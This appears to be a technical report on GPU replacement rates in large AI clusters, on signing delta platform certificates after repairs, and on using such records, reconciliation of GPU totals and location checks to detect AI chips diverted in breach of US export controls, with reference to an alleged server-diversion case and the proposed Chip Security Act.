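Whether an operator can have a delta certificate signed before each repaired server restarts depends partly on how many parts its technicians replace. The most widely quoted failure figures count interrupted jobs rather than replaced parts, and staff often clear the fault with a reset, without replacing anything.

### Interruptions

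In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, so a fault in one usually stops them all. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* traces half of them to GPUs or their built-in memory.

The rate has not changed much since. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on a cluster in Ohio. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised the figure to more than 54,000. For 100,000 GPUs, that would mean an interruption every 28 minutes before the changes and every 32 minutes after them, compared with every 30 minutes at the Llama 3 rate. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of automated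 repair, cites 15 to 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Operators define failures differently, so this gap isn't surprising.

At 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 18,600 interruptions a year, but far fewer would lead to a replaced part. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, searched 855 days of system logs from Delta, a University of Illinois cluster with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. The most fragile GPU hardware was a small helper processor that takes over work from the driver. When it fails, the server needs a reboot. One such failure took a server out of use for 23 hours, although a reboot fixed it.

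Memory faults often need no new part either, because the GPU can swap a bad row of memory for a spare row inside the chip. Delta's staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to make this swap. Errors on the links between GPUs can come from a bad GPU, a bad connector or careless installation, so reseating the GPU may fix them. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a 504-GPU cluster, link errors made up 29% of the hardware failures identified through NVIDIA's error codes, while memory errors made up 12%.

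### Replacements

Published counts of replaced GPUs are scarce. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports that six GPUs were replaced on Delta, among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. It puts the annual rates at 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, which implies four A100s and two H100s.

Two cards are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If H100 failures are independent, a count of two is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Cui and colleagues also found that Delta's H100s were busy only about 20% of the time in their first months, and a GPU that trains models around the clock may wear out faster.

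Higher estimates start from Meta's Llama 3 training run, in which Meta blamed 148 interruptions on faulty GPUs. If each had required a new card, the annual replacement rate would be about 6%. Adding the 72 interruptions from GPU memory gives 9%, which people often quote as a failure rate. Zeoli rejects that figure because most memory errors end with a remapped row and a restart. research-viewer's *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned estimate, puts replacements at 2.5% to 6% a year, with 4% as the central figure. It depends on a guess about how many of Meta's faulty GPUs recovered, so a count of replaced cards would deserve more weight if a large operator published one.

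*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites production network failure figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. Each month, 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail, and so do 0.051% of the switches at the top of the racks. That is about 0.7% of links and 0.6% of switches a year. A failed link may need only a new cable, so the rate for network cards should be lower.

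Recent replacement rates for memory modules and boards in AI servers are even harder to find. Wen and colleagues analyze 225 repairs of H100 machines and 2,567 repairs of machines with TPUs, Google's AI chips, but they don't give the fleet sizes needed to calculate rates.

### The workload for 100,000 GPUs

The calculation is short:

Parts replaced per year = parts in service × annual replacement rate

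A fleet of 100,000 GPUs fills 12,500 eight-GPU servers. If every replaced GPU gets its own delta certificate, the average number of delta certificates in a server's chain after five years is 8 GPUs × 5 years × the annual replacement rate per GPU.

| Annual rate | Where it comes from | GPUs replaced per year | Deltas per day | Average chain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | Delta's A100s | 360 | 1 | 0.1 |
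| 0.82% | Delta's H100s | 820 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 4% | The unsigned central estimate | 4,000 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 6% | Every "faulty GPU" in the Llama 3 run | 6,000 | 16 | 2.4 |

Cheaper parts add to this because there are so many of them. If each GPU has one network card and every failed link means a new card, Alibaba's rate gives about 680 card replacements a year. The fleet has 400,000 memory modules if each server has 32, like the sample XE9680. An assumed annual replacement rate of 0.5% would mean 2,000 new modules, more than twice the number of GPUs replaced at Delta's H100 rate. Together, the cards and modules would add about seven delta certificates a day.

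That makes roughly 8 to 24 deltas a day, and an average chain of 1.2 to 3.5 deltas per server after five years. This count excludes motherboards, since a new one usually brings a new TPM and needs a new platform certificate. One delta can cover several parts, which would lower the numbers.

Even 24 signatures a day is a trivial load for a computer. Errors are a bigger concern. At the high end of the range, if each delta certificate had a 1% chance of being lost or faulty, about 3% of servers, or roughly 400 machines, would have a broken chain after five years.

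A few servers will also have much longer chains of deltas than the average. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ranked the servers in a production cluster with thousands of GPUs by their failure history. The top 5% went on to have 64% of the failures, nearly 13 times their proportional share. If replacements followed the same pattern and the same servers stayed at the top for five years, each of the 625 servers in the top 5% would collect between 16 and 45 deltas, while the rest would average about one or fewer. That range is an upper limit, because some failure-prone servers become reliable once a part is replaced, and many failures don't require a new part. Still, an operator should expect a few hundred servers to collect so many deltas that a new full certificate makes more sense than another delta.

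### From fault to return to service

Wen and colleagues describe Google's repair loop. With the spare and the firmware update added, a repair goes roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software notices errors and takes the server offline.
2. A set of stress tests runs for many hours. If the server passes, it goes back to work.
3. If it fails, software picks the likeliest culprit from more than 100 replaceable parts. Hard cases go to an expert.
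4. The technician tries the least drastic remedy first. For a suspected CPU, Google's plan is to reseat it, then replace it, then replace the motherboard.
5. If the remedy is a new part, a spare comes out of stock, and the operator brings its firmware to the version that the rest of the fleet runs.
6. The stress tests run again. If the server fails, the repair returns to step 3.
7. The server goes back into service.

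The best time to sign a delta is between steps 6 and 7. If the technician replaces GPU-1004 with GPU-1009 and the server still fails because the real fault is in the GPU baseboard, a delta signed after that first swap would be accurate but soon out of date. A single delta signed after the final test can list the net result of all the attempts.

The issuer needs inventories from both before and after the repair. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, describes a firmware rollout that halted automatically because too many servers had restarted badly, although those servers had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. An issuer who looks at a server only after a repair can likewise mistake an older change for part of the repair.

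Signing need not add much delay, because the retest already takes hours. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* lists several layers of testing, from NVIDIA's diagnostic tools to a trial run of a language model across several servers. While the tests run, the issuer can compare the inventories, check the repair ticket and challenge the new GPU. When the server passes, an automated service can sign within seconds.

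Having a person sign the next working day is slower, but it idles only a small share of the fleet. At 24 repairs a day, a one-day wait keeps 24 servers with 192 GPUs idle at any time, which is 0.2% of the fleet. Operators still work hard to reduce delays, though. Google's diagnosis software shortened the average H100 repair by 18.3%, give or take 7.6 points, and a one-day wait for a signature could easily cancel that saving.

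Most maintenance needs no delta. sysdesign-wiki's *Maintaining large-scale AI capacity at Meta* (2024), a summary of Meta's own account, mentions thousands of disruptive maintenance tasks a day and more than 50 components that receive updates. These updates need deltas only if the component list includes firmware revisions. In that case, one drive update across the fleet would require 12,500 new deltas, more than a year of repairs would require. Issuers who plan to use deltas for repairs should leave firmware revisions out of the component list.

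### Parts that move between servers

To find out whether a GPU or its socket is at fault, a technician may move the GPU to a healthy server. If the errors follow the GPU, the GPU is faulty, and if they stay with the original server, the fault is in its socket or board.

During the test, neither server matches its component list. Signing a delta for every change would take four, two when the GPU moves out and two when it moves back, and the lists would end up as they started. It's simpler to mark both servers as under repair, keep them out of service, and sign only for differences that remain at the end. If the GPU returns to its original server, no delta is needed. If it stays in the new one, each server needs one delta, and the operator should make sure both get signed, because otherwise one GPU will be on two lists.

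The technician's notes are a poor basis for these delta certificates. Wen and colleagues mention wrongly recorded repairs, and cases where a technician reseated several parts at once and nobody could tell afterwards which had been faulty. Comparing inventories avoids the problem because the issuer needs to know which parts are in the server, not which one was faulty.

### Trays in rack-scale systems

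In newer systems, a whole rack works as one large accelerator. In NVIDIA's usual GB200 design, a rack has 72 GPUs spread over 18 compute trays. Meta's version spreads 72 GPUs over two racks. A compute tray combines CPUs, GPUs and network devices, and separate switch trays link the GPUs. The GPUs share circuit boards with the CPUs, so a technician can't pull out a single GPU, as they could in an XE9680, and will often exchange the whole tray instead.

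A compute tray starts its own operating system, much like a server. If it has its own TPM, it would naturally have its own platform certificate too. Exchanging a tray then needs no delta certificate, because the new tray arrives with its own certificate and the old tray's certificate leaves with it and stays accurate. A delta is needed later, when a depot replaces the failed board inside the old tray. The depot is a better place to sign the delta because it has fewer people and more time than a data center with an idle rack.

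Tray certificates don't identify the rack each tray belongs in, so a verifier could find 18 valid trays without learning that one came from another customer's rack. The operator has to keep its own list of which trays belong in each rack, or ask the manufacturer for a certificate that covers the rack, which would need a delta certificate every time a tray is replaced.

### Spares and refurbished parts

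Large operators keep many of their spares installed and powered. In Meta's Prometheus supercluster, more than 11% of the accelerators have either failed or sit idle until another one fails, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which takes Meta's figures from The Register. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says companies can end up buying 10% to 20% more hardware than they need, and Cui and colleagues project 5% to 20%.

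Switching to an installed spare server changes no component list, because the job moves and the hardware stays where it is. The operator also has more time to do the paperwork for the broken server, since a delay of a few hours matters little once the spare has taken over the job.

Spares kept in storage need more care. An operator can challenge each new GPU on a test bench when it arrives and store its public key with its serial number. When a technician fits the GPU months later, the issuer can check its key against the stored one.

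A removed GPU may also return to service, either because no one can reproduce its fault or because a depot has repaired it. If GPU-1004 returns to stock and then goes into SRV-0522, one chain will legitimately record it as removed and another as added. The stock system should therefore give every part a status, such as quarantined, under repair or ready for use, and the issuer should refuse to sign for a part that isn't ready. The operator also needs a fault history that follows each GPU from server to server. OwnYourAI's *Fine-grained Automated Failure Management for Extreme-Scale GPU Accelerated Systems* summarizes such a system for the Aurora supercomputer, with a central database of past events and a policy that escalates the repair when faults recur.

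### Signing without giving technicians a key

If every technician had a signing key on a laptop, one lost laptop could produce valid deltas for the whole fleet. A central signing service avoids this. The key stays in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents but doesn't release its key. The technician logs in with a personal account and submits a request, and the service signs only if:

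- a repair ticket for this server existed before the work began
- the stock system had set the spare aside for that ticket
- the inventories from before and after differ only in the parts on the ticket
- a new GPU has answered a challenge that the service itself chose
- the server has passed its final tests

All of these checks can run without a person, and paccor already accepts signatures from a remote server. Requests that fail a check should go to someone who can look at the machine.

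The service becomes a valuable target because whoever controls it can approve anything. A daily limit would keep an intruder to dozens of forged deltas, rather than thousands, before somebody noticed. An operator that normally needs 24 deltas a day could stop the service at 60 and require a second person to raise the limit during a recall. Automation also can't improve the evidence for parts without keys, such as memory modules.

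The operator is probably the right party to run the service. According to an article on DZone, a site for software developers, cloud providers buy most of their AI servers from equipment makers and depend on them for diagnosis and maintenance, with repair times that are uncertain and expensive. If equipment makers also had to sign every delta certificate, operators would have to wait for those signatures too.

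### What operators do now

No large operator seems to have said publicly that it records GPU repairs in delta certificates. Operators publish little about how they secure their hardware, so some may do this without announcing it. But the systems they do describe are meant to find faults and keep jobs running.

Google's diagnosis software represents each machine as a graph of its parts and connections, together with the repairs technicians have already tried. NVIDIA announced a related product, Minerva, in October 2026. According to *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026), it keeps a live map of GPUs, network cards, switches and cables, so an operator can trace a slow job to one component. *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (InfoQ, 2026) describes layered health checks and automatic repair steps at Netflix. A database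 of this kind could supply most of the information a delta certificate needs, but its entries aren't signed statements that an outsider could check.

Attestation has developed separately. A draft for the Open Compute Project by Lagar-Cavilla, Andersen and Edery (2021) describes several designs for data centers, including one in which a verifier challenges individual components on demand. The challenge identifies a component but does not record who approved it.

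NVIDIA's documentation suggests that platform certificates are not yet part of routine service. Its reference design for confidential computing has a checklist for the server model, GPUs, memory and network cards, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a validation report from the manufacturer or integrator as the evidence for the server. Stronger evidence comes from NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement*, whose overview lists 13 steps, from turning off drive encryption to turning it back on. None of them mentions a certificate, even though a new TPM invalidates any platform certificate that refers to the old one.

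The most likely reason is that operators have had little need for deltas. A company that checks only its own servers can manage with an internal database. It would gain more from deltas if a customer, an insurer or a buyer of used servers asked for proof. The cheapest way to provide it would be to connect a signing service to the existing database, so that closing a repair ticket also produced a delta.

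## Checking an owner who may want to hide a swap

An operator can check its own servers against an internal database, but an export regulator that suspects the operator of selling GPUs can't rely on that database. The Trusted Computing Group designed platform certificates mainly for buyers who want to know whether someone else tampered with a machine, but an owner suspected of a swap holds most of the evidence.

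| Evidence | Who controls it | What a dishonest owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Owner | Report copied serial numbers |
| Repair ticket and stock record | Owner | Write them before the swap |
| Delta certificate | Owner, if it holds the signing key | Sign for a repair that never happened |
| Removed part | Owner | Sell it and show an inspector another card |
| Original platform certificate | Manufacturer | Nothing to the text, but withhold later deltas |
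| Replies from the TPM and GPUs | Keys inside the chips | Forward the challenge to a chip elsewhere |

The word "authorized" also becomes less useful, because an owner can approve removing a GPU under its own rules and then break export law by selling it. A regulator therefore needs its own appraisal policy, which might accept the owner's signature for memory modules but not for GPUs.

### A warehouse of dummy servers

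The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an indictment unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that three people diverted AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", which posed as the final customer. They allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent.

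The press release doesn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it. The indictment refers to servers with H100, H200 and B200 GPUs.

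The manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers were gone and the defendants had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, one defendant and a broker allegedly loosened labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas. Nonpro Archive reports that the indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases for data-center space.

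An inspector who compared the stickers with a shipping list would have found that the numbers matched. A platform certificate check would have failed at the TPM challenge, because a replica that doesn't work can't respond, but switching the server on would also have exposed it. The certificate is useful when the server works and the inspector needs to know whether it is the one the manufacturer exported, with the same GPUs inside.

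The table compares the alleged method with some others that an owner could try.

| What is in the warehouse | Platform certificate check | What the inspector would also need |
|---|---|---|
| A non-working replica (the alleged method) | Fails | Power, and permission to start the server |
| A working replica that forwards the TPM challenge to the real server | Can pass if it also copies the inventory | A direct connection to the TPM, or a reliable location check |
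| The real server without its GPUs, and no delta | Fails | Nothing more |
| The real server without its GPUs, and a delta from the owner | Passes if the policy accepts the owner's deltas | A record of where the GPUs went |
| The real server with other GPUs that report the old serial numbers | Passes | A challenge to each GPU, and its original key on record |
| The real server, which leaves for China the next week | Passes | Repeated location checks |

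Most of these checks need a running server. Remote access would let a regulator repeat them without a visit, but not on a server in a box, and few warehouses could power thousands of eight-GPU machines at once. An inspector would have to test a sample. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector picks *n* at random from a large stock, then:

Chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

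If every server is a replica, one test is enough to find one. If 10% are replicas, testing 30 servers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, and if only 1% are, it takes about 300 tests to reach 95%. These figures assume that the inspector chooses which servers to test and that the owner can't bring in genuine servers beforehand. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues for random or very short-notice inspections for this reason. Rehman writes as a non-lawyer, but the allegation that the defendants prepared the warehouse before an inspection supports this argument.

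### Where a removed GPU goes

The "removed" entry in the XE9680's first delta certificate records that GPU-1004 left the server, but not where it went. A verifier who later checks SRV-0417 has no reason to look for that GPU. This is fine for a buyer who wants to know what is in the server, but an export regulator may care most about the GPU that was removed.

An owner could exploit this by declaring healthy GPUs faulty. Suppose 1% of a fleet of 100,000 GPUs needs replacing each year, but the owner reports 4%. The extra 3,000 GPUs would fill 375 eight-GPU servers. A regulator would struggle to call 4% implausible, because published figures and estimates range from 0.36% to 6%.

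The owner would still have to fill the empty sockets. If it buys 3,000 replacements, the seller can see the orders and ask for the failed cards back. If it leaves the sockets empty, the fleet shrinks. A regulator can use both facts by balancing the totals:

GPUs received = installed + in stock + returned + destroyed + unexplained

For example, a site receives 1,000 servers containing 8,000 GPUs, and later 100 replacement GPUs. A year later, an inspector finds 8,000 GPUs installed and 10 in the stockroom. The manufacturer confirms that 70 were returned, and a witness has signed for 15 that were destroyed. That leaves five of the 8,100 GPUs unexplained, and the "removed" entries in the delta certificates help identify them. The number of GPUs received should come from the sellers, since the owner could leave deliveries out.

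**Returning the failed part** is the easiest remedy, because manufacturers often ask for it anyway. The manufacturer would challenge the GPU on arrival and sign a receipt listing the GPU's serial number and public key. If the GPU is too damaged to reply, the manufacturer has to rely on markings and physical inspection, and an owner might send back a dead card with a working card's label. Markings on the chip itself would be better evidence than a sticker.

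Some owners will want to destroy failed GPUs instead. A photograph of crushed cards is weak evidence, since a serial number sticker may be on the wrong card. If the GPU still works, an independent witness can challenge it, record its key and then watch someone destroy the chip itself, which a repair shop could otherwise move to another card. At the replacement rates from Delta's H100s and the Llama 3 run, a fleet of 100,000 would have roughly 70 to 500 GPUs to destroy each month, few enough for a single monthly visit.

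A registry that tracks each GPU would connect these records. When an issuer signs a "removed" entry, the registry would mark the GPU as in transit and set a deadline for the next event: installation in another server, arrival in a stockroom, return or destruction. If a GPU later answered a challenge with a key on the destroyed list, the registry would raise an alarm. A delta certificate can already hold a return number in its issuer-defined properties, but someone other than the owner has to confirm the return.

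### What Congress is considering

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* records a 42–0 committee vote for it on March 26, 2026. The Supermicro-linked indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) carried a report that the Senate's annual defense bill would include it. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

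Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the act in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips and the computers that contain them. It could choose among:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable
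- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The June text doesn't mention platform certificates or delta certificates, though Commerce could presumably accept them as part of an audit or another method. It does require a US company that attests to its chips to certify that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The certification covers repair only to the extent that the company or a subsidiary does the work or directly supervises it. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) required only control and operation, so the drafters have apparently noticed that chips can leave a company's control during repair. They haven't specified what proof of repair or disposal a company must keep, or how it should account for repairs that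 the certification doesn't cover, such as unsupervised work at a manufacturer's depot.

Huizenga's text would also allow Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. This is close to the registry that removed GPUs need, but Commerce wouldn't have to keep it. Those required to supply information for it include designers, sellers and distributors, but the text doesn't name repairers. The requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States, so they wouldn't track a GPU between its removal from a server in Virginia and an illegal export.

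Another bill could help expose false repairs by encouraging technicians to report healthy GPUs being sent out as scrap. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as described by Congress Docket, would reward and protect people who report export violations. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and it then went to the House.

### Location software and silent GPUs

NVIDIA announced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the US that rent out GPUs. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also continue visiting customer sites after shipment.

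A program that the customer installs on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA describes an integrity check, run daily or on demand, that uses the GPU's signed firmware measurements. The check supports the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not Hopper. Of the GPUs in the indictment, it would therefore cover the B200 but not the H100 or H200, and it wouldn't cover the sample XE9680.

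Location is the service's weak point when the owner isn't trusted. The service groups machines by the site where the customer enrolled them, and NVIDIA's description doesn't explain how it would detect a false site. The description also covers alerts about failing parts, but not platform certificates or what happens to a GPU after removal.

Signal timing is harder to fake. A trusted server sends the GPU a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the GPU seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through optical fiber takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore required a reply within 10 milliseconds, a GPU in Shenzhen would fail even if a machine in Singapore forwarded the challenge. Timing can therefore distinguish between distant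 countries, but not between nearby buildings, provided the chip signs quickly and nobody has extracted its key.

Repairs complicate this because a dead GPU and a smuggled one that someone has taken offline both stop replying. At the two replacement rates used above, between 2 and 16 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 would permanently stop replying each day. Huizenga's text would allow a reasonable time to verify or repair a failed security mechanism before anyone has to report it, but it doesn't set out how to account for a GPU that never replies again. A manufacturer's delta certificate could document why the GPU left its server, and a return receipt could show where it went.

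### The arguments over such checks

Supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about whether location checks will work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says employees of NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him they could build the feature. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the employees put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Prototypes show that the method can work, but not how often it would raise false alarms in a large fleet with daily repairs.

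*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that some industry groups fear losing foreign sales, but companies that back the bill reject this concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the US approve more exports, because the US could detect diversion afterwards. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also supports the bill. Fleet Intelligence is free, so the main expenses for repairs would probably be returning parts and paying witnesses.

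Giving the regulator only chip locations would reveal less than giving it a full set of delta certificates. Some customers also worry that a tracking feature could become a way to shut chips down. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that NVIDIA's tool can't switch off a GPU, even a smuggled one. Under Huizenga's text, the act can't be read as an instruction to require kill switches. Foster plans a bill that would go further by requiring an advanced GPU to have a license to operate, which would be checked before the GPU could connect. A spare GPU would then presumably need a license before a repaired server could use it.

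Foreign governments may object to a US agency keeping a list of the chips in their data centers. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips, which NVIDIA denied. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries with data-localization or privacy laws, but doesn't specify a solution. For repairs, the manufacturer could receive failed GPUs at a depot in the data center's country and report only each chip's key and whether it came back. The regulator could then reconcile its totals without seeing the operator's repair records.
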